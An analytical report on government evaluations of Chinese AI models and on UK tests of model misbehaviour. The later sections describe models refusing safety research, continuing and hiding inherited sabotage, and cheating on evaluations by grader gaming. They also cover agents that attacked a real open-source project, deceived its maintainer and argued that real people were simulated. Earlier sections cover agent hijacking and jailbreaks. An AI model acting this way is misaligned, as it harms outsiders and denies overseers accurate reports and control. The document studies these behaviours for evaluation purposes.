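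The estimates of GLM-5.3's lag conflict, and the difference of two or three months matters. Z.ai released the model on 14 August. A four-month lag puts it level with models from mid-April, when Mythos Preview had just appeared. A lag of six to seven months puts it level with models from January or February, before the jump in cyber ability that UK AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimates for GLM-5.2 agree better, as CAISI and UK AISI both found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, using largely different tests.

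### Weak points in the method

In the 2025 results, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 by almost 18 points on OTIS-AIME 2025 but lost to it by 7 on Cybench, so neither was better in general. Using a single ability score assumes that models differ only in their position on one scale, which these results contradict. A combined score can still be a useful summary, but its value depends on how much mathematics and hacking each contribute.

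Despite CAISI's equal weights, the domains have very unequal effects on the lag. In a one-parameter model, the ranking of two AI systems that attempt the same tasks depends only on their weighted average scores. The table below uses the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro report to show where GPT-5.5's lead came from. The shares are approximate because CAISI also included some older benchmarks in its fit.

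| Domain | GPT-5.5's average lead, in percentage points | Share of the total lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 39 | 39% |
| Abstract reasoning | 33 | 33% |
| Software engineering | 20.5 | 20.5% |
| Natural sciences | 5.5 | 5.5% |
| Mathematics | 2 | 2% |

Cyber and abstract reasoning accounted for almost three-quarters of the lead, and each was measured by a single benchmark. Mathematics was weighted equally but had hardly any effect, because all the leading models solve nearly all the problems. The gap would be much smaller than eight months for a reader interested mainly in scientific questions, and might be larger for one interested in cyber-attacks.

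The cyber part also depends on an estimate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the IRT model to fill in the rest. This method can adjust for the difficulty of the tasks V4 Pro attempted, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro. CAISI marked the figure as imputed but gave no margin of error and did not say how many tasks V4 Pro had attempted.

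The one-parameter equation also assumes that every task separates strong from weak models equally well, and it makes no allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions such as those in GPQA. It is designed for tasks that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench and ExploitBench give partial credit, and CAISI did not explain how it handled partial scores. CAISI justified the simple equation by its "strong predictive performance" and promised a fuller account of the method. A table of predicted and actual scores would show how well the equation fits.

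SWE-bench Verified is a questionable choice for 2026. OpenAI, which developed it, concluded in a February audit that it no longer measured coding ability well, The Decoder reported. Some models had been trained on the problems, and many of the problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. CAISI still used the benchmark in May and July. Including it probably made the Chinese models' lag look shorter, if anything, because V4 Pro was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench.

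PortBench is the better test of new work, but outsiders cannot run it or inspect its tasks. They have to trust that CAISI marked the answers correctly and did not choose programming languages or tools that suit American models. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but used cloud services for the American ones, so the private tasks left its control only when it tested American models. That could have allowed someone to train on the tasks, though there is no evidence that anyone did. CAISI could reduce both concerns by letting an independent laboratory run PortBench without giving the tasks to any developer.

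Little criticism has been published. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), an article on a minor technology site, mentions a popular Hacker News discussion in which users called the DeepSeek evaluation a "hit piece". The article links the complaint to CAISI's use of private benchmarks, though the discussion may have been about the 2025 report. CAISI does not appear to have replied. The charge of bias is weak if it means that CAISI picked the benchmarks after seeing the results, because CAISI committed to the set in advance. The charge is stronger against the decision to give abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight, which CAISI did not explain.

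## Security, censorship, cost and adoption in the reports on Chinese models

In its reports on Chinese models, CAISI also measured how easily outsiders can mislead or misuse the models, how closely their answers follow Chinese state narratives, what they cost to run and how widely people use them. Only the DeepSeek report of September 2025 covers all four topics.

| Report | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | Censorship | Cost | Adoption |
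|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

The later assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 deal only with cyber ability.

### Agent hijacking

CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack that plants malicious instructions in data an agent may read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the week's emails, one of which contains a stranger's instruction to forward the user's login codes. If the agent obeys, the stranger has hijacked it. A model that is easy to hijack is a poor product for this purpose, but the weakness is not evidence that its developer meant harm, because the attacker is a third party.

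CAISI began with AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking) and gives the agent tools for each. CAISI first tried it on agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In CAISI's 2025 report, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details in a simulation. The ratio alone doesn't show how great the danger is, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% both give 12. Press accounts give some of the underlying rates. The older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe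 and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance or by one unlucky choice of attack.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI used HijackEval, its own private benchmark, in which the agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid attacks in all three kinds of data and gave the attacker four goals. It tried 31 attacks from public sources on a practice set, picked the most effective one for each model, goal and kind of data, and then measured that attack on fresh scenarios. It used fresh scenarios because the best of 31 attacks on any one set does well there partly by luck.

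None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model and counted how many it had to try. GLM-5.2 appeared to require more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

The tailored attacks are the better test, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. But CAISI tried them with only one attacker goal and one kind of data, with five searches per model, so GLM-5.2 might be easier to attack for someone with a different goal. The American models also had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their system-level safeguards on, as customers get them, and tested the Chinese models without any, as people who download the weights get them. This is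 a fair comparison of what people use, but it cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from the models themselves.

### Safeguards against misuse

With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests in the 2025 tests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic gave ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models on requests about phishing, malware and similar subjects. The ranges probably cover particular categories of request, which would explain why 94% is slightly below the DeepSeek range. These figures measure how well refusals withstand jailbreaking, and a user who asked without a jailbreak would see more refusals.

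CAISI measured safeguards in more detail for GLM-5.2. It wrote 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose and tested each with and without a jailbreak. For each model, it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. An AI grader judged whether the answer complied fully. CAISI also measured the share of relevant keywords in the answer, because a jailbroken model may agree to help but produce nothing useful.

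GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, even with a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Each request accounts for more than three percentage points, so small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

In CAISI's agent test, however, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI gave the model ten of ExploitBench's exploit-writing tasks and recorded how many messages it completed, up to a limit of 300, before it refused or a safeguard stopped it.

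The two results are compatible because the agent tasks don't mention a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to respond to the user's stated purpose, which a criminal can leave out. However, security staff also write exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such tasks would be useless to them. The ten tasks show that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't stop this kind of work, which is a limitation, but not how a developer should separate attackers from defenders.

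GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count against the model even though it would not help anyone make a weapon.

These results have limited meaning for an open-weight model, because users can alter its weights to remove the refusals, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI did not test altered versions and called its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Good refusals may still deter casual misuse, but they offer little protection against someone who can remove them or find a copy with them already removed.

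Z.ai took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds and said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Critics replied that the safeguards would be hard to enforce after release. That is certainly true of the screening and monitoring, because a user who hosts the model can leave them off.

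CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no such results. Chinese companies rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It gave no comparable figure for American companies.

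### Censorship

For the 2025 report, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. It linked the questions to Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points it considered inaccurate or misleading, and checked which of these each answer endorsed. If a question has four talking points and the answer agrees with one, the answer scores 25%. A model's score is the average over all questions.

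CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models, but the difference depends heavily on language. According to TechRepublic, V3.1 agreed with 12% of the talking points in Chinese and 5% in English, while the American models agreed with 2% to 3%. The gap in English is therefore only two or three percentage points. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so this tendency comes from the model itself, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

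For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI added Spanish and Arabic and expanded the set of questions. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its answers agreed with 7% in English and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned that these scores cannot be compared with the first report's, so the rise from 12% to 26% does not show that Chinese models became more censored in the autumn of 2025.

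Other tests have produced very different results. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information in response to 60% of prompts about false pro-Beijing claims. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave answers in English, French and Japanese that were almost identical to those in Mandarin. Both studies tested chatbots, to which the companies can add filters, and NewsGuard built its prompts around specific falsehoods. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the questions, so comparisons between models on the same questions, such as CAISI's, are more informative.

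CAISI's score can also miss refusals, the most obvious form of censorship. A model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings endorses no talking point, so it could get a low score. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek refused more often than the other two chatbots, which suggests that an alignment score alone may understate how much it withholds.

Fortune (2026) described research that traced Chinese state narratives into the training data of Western models. The researchers found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. The 2% to 3% that American models scored may partly reflect such material. If so, using those models as a baseline slightly understates the influence of state media on the Chinese models.

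American companies often build their own models from Chinese ones. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose own answer had denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that the new model's answer was that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. This is one experiment by a firm that sells customised models, and CTGT built the model for financial work. But it shows that a censorship score for a Chinese model does not automatically apply to models derived from it.

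### Cost

Developers charge by the token, but a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use if it needs more of them to finish a task. CAISI therefore compares the cost of completed tasks. For V4 Pro, it took the tasks that both V4 Pro and an American model solved, and calculated each model's average token cost per task at the developers' list prices.

CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and that it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven.

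The list prices, in dollars per million tokens, show why the answer varies so much from task to task. "Cached" input is text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of an agent's record.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

A mathematics problem needs little input and a lot of reasoning. If each model writes 20,000 tokens, V4 Pro costs about 7 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 9 cents. If V4 Pro uses 30,000 tokens for the same answer, it costs over 10 cents, more than GPT-5.4 mini. An agent task with 1 million tokens of new input, 9 million of cached input and 400,000 of output would cost $3.26 with V4 Pro and $3.23 with GPT-5.4 mini.

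In 2025 CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion. It found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. MeriTalk reported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more, but if GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents and V3.1 costs a dollar, V3.1 costs 54% more.

CAISI's V4 Pro report does not explain the reversal. One likely reason is that CAISI used a more expensive American model for comparison than it had in 2025. *DeepSeek R1 vs GPT-5 mini*, a comparison page by the software vendor Future AGI, lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 mini costs three times as much for input and more than twice as much for output. At GPT-5 mini's price, the 20,000-token mathematics answer would cost 4 cents, compared with 7 cents for V4 Pro. The Chinese model and some of the benchmarks had also changed, so price is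 probably not the whole explanation. TechRepublic attributed the 2025 result to DeepSeek's short context window and slow responses, but CAISI's summary mentions neither, and a slow response does not in itself use more tokens.

CAISI's cost method leaves out money spent on failed attempts, so a model that solves half as many tasks as another may look cheap even though its user also pays for the failures. This probably matters little for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall ability is similar. CAISI also left out PortBench, because the method cannot yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

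Cost findings go out of date quickly. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launch, and that DeepSeek was charging about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's spring comparison is now of little use for judging which country's models are cheaper.

### Adoption

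CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. The count started from a low base because DeepSeek had released R1 that month. DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. TechRepublic reported that this was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison had received in its first month. iHLS, a security news site, reported that modified versions of Chinese models outnumbered those of models from leading American companies.

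The Kimi K2 Thinking report describes an exception to this rapid Chinese growth. A month after its release, Kimi had only 10% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss had. Kimi had so few downloads even though it was the most capable Chinese model at the time.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and an automated system may download the same files every night without anyone using them. OpenRouter counts actual requests, but only from developers who use its service, and they may be unusually willing to switch to a cheaper model. These figures can show that interest in Chinese models rose sharply, but not what share of the world's AI use runs on them.

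More recent usage figures come from outside CAISI. The Chinese safety group Fangcun AI said DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October 2026, with about 33.6 trillion tokens, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

### The dispute over the 2025 report

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" went further than CAISI's report. CAISI wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that its measurements had known methodological limitations, as MeriTalk pointed out. Lutnick also said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted that a congressman soon cited the report to support a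 ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that NIST had turned open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. In CAISI's tests, a simulated attacker stole simulated credentials from an agent that was too easily fooled, but a reader could easily take "exfiltrated user login credentials" to mean that DeepSeek was spying on people. Hartford's point doesn't refute the security findings, since a company whose agent hands over its passwords suffers the same loss whoever receives them.

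Critics have a better argument about the choice of comparisons. The administration's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI tested them for Chinese propaganda but did not publish a similar test of American models for American political bias. MeriTalk noted that the American models did not include xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. CAISI also compared DeepSeek with the best American model to show that it lagged in performance, but with the much cheaper GPT-5-mini to show that it cost more. Each comparison is reasonable, but together they make it look as if a single rival beat DeepSeek on every count, when no buyer can get GPT-5's ability at GPT-5-mini's price.

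CAISI described its benchmarks and scoring, and it tested weights that anyone can download. Others can repeat the tests that use public questions, but not those on private benchmarks such as HijackEval. CAISI has also published results that do not suit the administration's message. It found V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks, Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, and GLM-5.2 resistant to every public hijacking attack CAISI tried.

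The GLM-5.2 result is the strongest evidence against Lutnick's broader claim. If a Chinese developer can release a model that resists these attacks, DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 came from how it trained its models, not from their being foreign. The measurements in the 2025 report are reasonably sound for three DeepSeek models, but they do not support a general warning about foreign AI.

CAISI's tone had become more restrained by 2026. The 2025 announcement had "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title, and its first quotation was from Lutnick. The web report on V4 Pro has a neutral title and quotes no politicians, and CAISI summed up GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as "mixed". The change had begun by December 2025, when CAISI published its Kimi K2 Thinking report in a similarly plain style.

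CAISI explained its cost comparison and its tests of GLM-5.2 in useful detail, but its coverage narrowed. It has not published a censorship score or an adoption count for a Chinese model since the Kimi K2 Thinking report. Semafor described a debate within the Trump administration over whether Chinese open-weight models could spread Beijing's views in the United States. The officials involved have no published CAISI censorship score for any Chinese model released in 2026.

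## Tests of how models behave, and the UK institute's own incident

CAISI's reports on Chinese models measure what the models can do and what outsiders can make them do. UK AISI has also tested what models do on their own initiative when a task gives them an opportunity to break the rules. A cyber range can show that a model can break into a network, but not whether it would attack an uninvolved person's software because that looked like a way in.

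### From "can" to "will"

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes measuring misbehaviour as a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capabilities. Misbehaviour depends on the situation, so a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly in a situation the test didn't include.

Evaluators therefore need scenarios that resemble real work, because a model may act differently if it recognises a test. They also need to read transcripts, the full records of a model's reasoning and actions, to see whether it followed the rules.

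UK AISI had criticised other researchers' tests of this kind in July 2025. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of them relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers overrated chimpanzees' use of sign language. Researchers who run such tests replied that extreme scenarios show what a model will do under some conditions, even if they don't prove that it would misbehave in ordinary use. It is fair to judge the tests UK AISI has published since then by the same criteria.

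### Sabotage of safety research

In November 2025 UK AISI reported tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks that would change the behaviour or autonomy of future models. A model acting to protect itself or its successors could sabotage the work, for example by adding a subtle bug to a tool for overseeing AI.

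None of the three models did so, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to do the work, citing concerns about the direction of the research or about their involvement in their own training. An open refusal is less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but it still delays safety research. It also makes the result less informative, because a model that refuses a task has no further chance to sabotage it.

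AISI's post does not give the number of runs. The full account, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), covers four models and reports no confirmed sabotage by any of them. AI Tech Connect, a technology site, names GPT-5 as the fourth model and reports 270 scenarios, but it is a weak source for both details.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, tested four newer Anthropic models in 297 scenarios. The scenarios varied in the research's purpose and method, and in whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed the flagged cases. Again, no model sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two newest models rarely refused.

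If UK AISI ran each of the 297 scenarios once per model, a model that sabotages 1% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of sabotaging none of them. A sabotage rate well above 1% is therefore unlikely in scenarios like these, provided the model behaved as it would outside a test.

UK AISI added a second test, in which the model took over a task partway through. Another model had written the earlier part of the transcript, including reasoning and actions aimed at sabotage. The model under test could then report the sabotage, correct it or continue it.

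| Model | Continued the sabotage | Hid it, among cases of continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

The last column covers only cases where the earlier transcript included reasoning about sabotage. "Hid it" means the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as harmless.

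The difference between 3% and 4% is too small to matter. Mythos Preview's tendency to hide what it was doing is more worrying, though the 65% must come from few cases, because the model rarely continued the sabotage. AISI could not explain this tendency. A model may never face this situation in practice, although it could if it inherited another model's work on a shared project.

### Cheating

UK AISI found rule-breaking more often in its ordinary capability tests, which were not designed to provoke it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Searching the internet for the solution to a hacking task is an example. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

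A language model searched the transcripts of UK AISI's cyber tests for attempts to cheat and found some by every model tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures because the monitoring model can miss attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI suspected that the details of a developer's training matter more than ability.

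Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they did not always admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

CAISI studied the same problem in its own records. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides cheating into solution contamination (finding the answer somewhere) and grader gaming (exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring). It counts only runs in which cheating led to a pass. Such runs made up at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, 0.1% and 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified (one figure for each kind of cheating) and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. These rates are much lower than UK AISI's mainly because UK AISI also counted failed attempts.

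On CVE-Bench, some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended security flaw, and the scoring program counted this as a solution. Suppose a model attempts 100 such tasks and passes 50, five of them by crashing the server. It scores 50% but has shown the intended skill on only 45%. Its true ability probably lies between the two, since it might have solved some of the five properly if crashing the server had not counted.

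An error of this size matters when scores are close. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, Opus 4 led GPT-5 on CVE-Bench by 1.1 percentage points, so a difference in how often the two models cheated could have decided which ranked higher. It could not explain why both scored about 30 points above DeepSeek V3.1.

Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to search transcripts for cheating, close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the task. AISI says that its staff read transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results. This is reassuring about the spring's cyber scores, but only as far as reviewers can recognise cheating. They may find that harder as models improve, and reading transcripts already slows evaluations down. AISI noted that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

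### GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises

On 28 September 2026 UK AISI published a test of a more harmful kind of rule-breaking. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model working on a security exercise would attack outsiders. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on, often written by people with no connection to the target. The test was based on real events that summer, including UK AISI's own incident in July.

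In each scenario, the model had to solve a difficult security challenge on a network, and the instructions listed which parts of the network were in scope. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, generated every response from the network and the internet, so the tested model could not reach any real person or system. UK AISI had an AI model write 100 such scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

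Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 was tested on only some of the scenarios. The gap between Astra and Sol is not due to chance. It would be more than four times its standard error even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results per model.

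The rates are minimums for these scenarios, because many runs ended before the model had finished what it was attempting. They are weak evidence about everyday use. UK AISI had told the scenario-writing model which kinds of situation were likely to bring out the behaviour, so 29.2% is the rate in scenarios designed to elicit it.

Unclear instructions explain much, but not all, of the behaviour. On the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often broken the rules, Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The Wilson interval for the lower rate is about 3% to 19%. UK AISI had found this sort of control condition missing from other researchers' tests in 2025.

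Astra also asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs of those ten scenarios, which neither older model ever did. No operator was present, and Astra received only an automatic message to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of the runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The message is the default in UK AISI's testing software, so models in other evaluations may have faced the same ambiguity.

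### Evaluation awareness

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the sabotage tests, suspicion would probably make a model look safer than it is, but in the Astra test it could have made the model look more dangerous, since a model that believes everyone around it is simulated has less reason to hold back. Souly and colleagues believe this may explain some of Astra's attacks.

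UK AISI's simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. For the November 2025 tests, it built a scaffold on top of Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for testing behaviour, to imitate a coding agent working inside a company. Models mentioned that they might be in a test much less often with the scaffold than with Petri alone. But this measure misses models that recognise a test without saying so.

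The institute therefore also asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It asked which of two transcripts looked more like a test, and also asked about each transcript alone. To find out what made a test recognisable, it took summaries of tasks that its own staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them in the simulated company. The models could not reliably tell these runs from the originals, but they did recognise the safety research scenarios as tests. AISI concluded that the simulated surroundings were now largely realistic but that the tasks still looked like tests.

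In April all four models could still reliably pick out the test scenarios when asked. Without that prompt, they may not assess whether a task is a test while working on it.

An agent can also learn more from its test environment than evaluators expect. In another experiment, which AISI published in April, an agent called OpenClaw worked inside the institute's closed test environment. Despite countermeasures, it identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

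For the Astra test, UK AISI checked the transcript for the errors that the model said it had found in the simulation. Some were real mistakes by the simulating model, but others did not exist. The simulating model could go back and correct its mistakes, but Astra remained suspicious. A later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), left Astra out of some experiments because it was too aware of the simulation for the results to be trusted. The same study found that Claude Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier Anthropic models, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well when it suspects nothing.

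No measure has solved this problem, which also affects developers' own tests. OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a September revision, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models say this in real use too. This is sound advice, because a model that harms real people is dangerous even if it mistakes them for simulated ones.

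### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
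|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into the project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

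Security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited real-world effects. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others who were affected. It published a detailed technical report within about a week.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which means the models were not in the form that customers get.

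AISI named several causes within its own control. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents sometimes acted the same way when the instructions were correct. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

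UK AISI had received warnings before the incident. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the thoroughness of the institute's disclosure, but asked why the test had gone ahead without better monitoring and controls four days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked outside systems. UK AISI's report on cheating, also published four days before the runs began, described an earlier warning, when a model given an unsolvable task tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert.

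The agent's messages reached real people, so nobody can dismiss the behaviour as something that models do only in simulations. UK AISI had also not anticipated the extent of some of the agent's conduct, including its deception of strangers. The institute acknowledged in September that it still lacked a good way to find kinds of failure that no earlier model had shown, as Help Net Security noted.

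However, the case is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, since some agents built on what others had left. The faulty instructions also make it hard to separate the model's tendencies from the institute's mistakes. In a simulation, researchers can repeat one situation many times, change a single sentence and compare several models without putting anyone at risk.

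The Mythos 5 agent went back and forth on whether its surroundings were simulated, even though its actions had real consequences. According to Obsolete, it eventually wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on.

### The October analysis of causes

On 23 October UK AISI published an analysis that combined the real case with controlled experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Long-running agents work from a summary of what they have done, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

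After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With 16 additions, it still continued in every observed run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, though it still continued in 3 of 25 of those runs (a Wilson interval of about 4% to 30%).

The researchers suggest that training may have taught Mythos 5 to judge a situation correctly when asked, but not to apply that judgement during long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of the training. If they are right, asking a model what it would do is not a reliable way to learn how it will behave during such tasks.

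Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. One was that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must belong to an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument led to the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Random mistakes would sometimes have led to the opposite conclusion, so this is good evidence for what the researchers call motivated reasoning, in which a model finds reasons to believe that what it is already doing is allowed.

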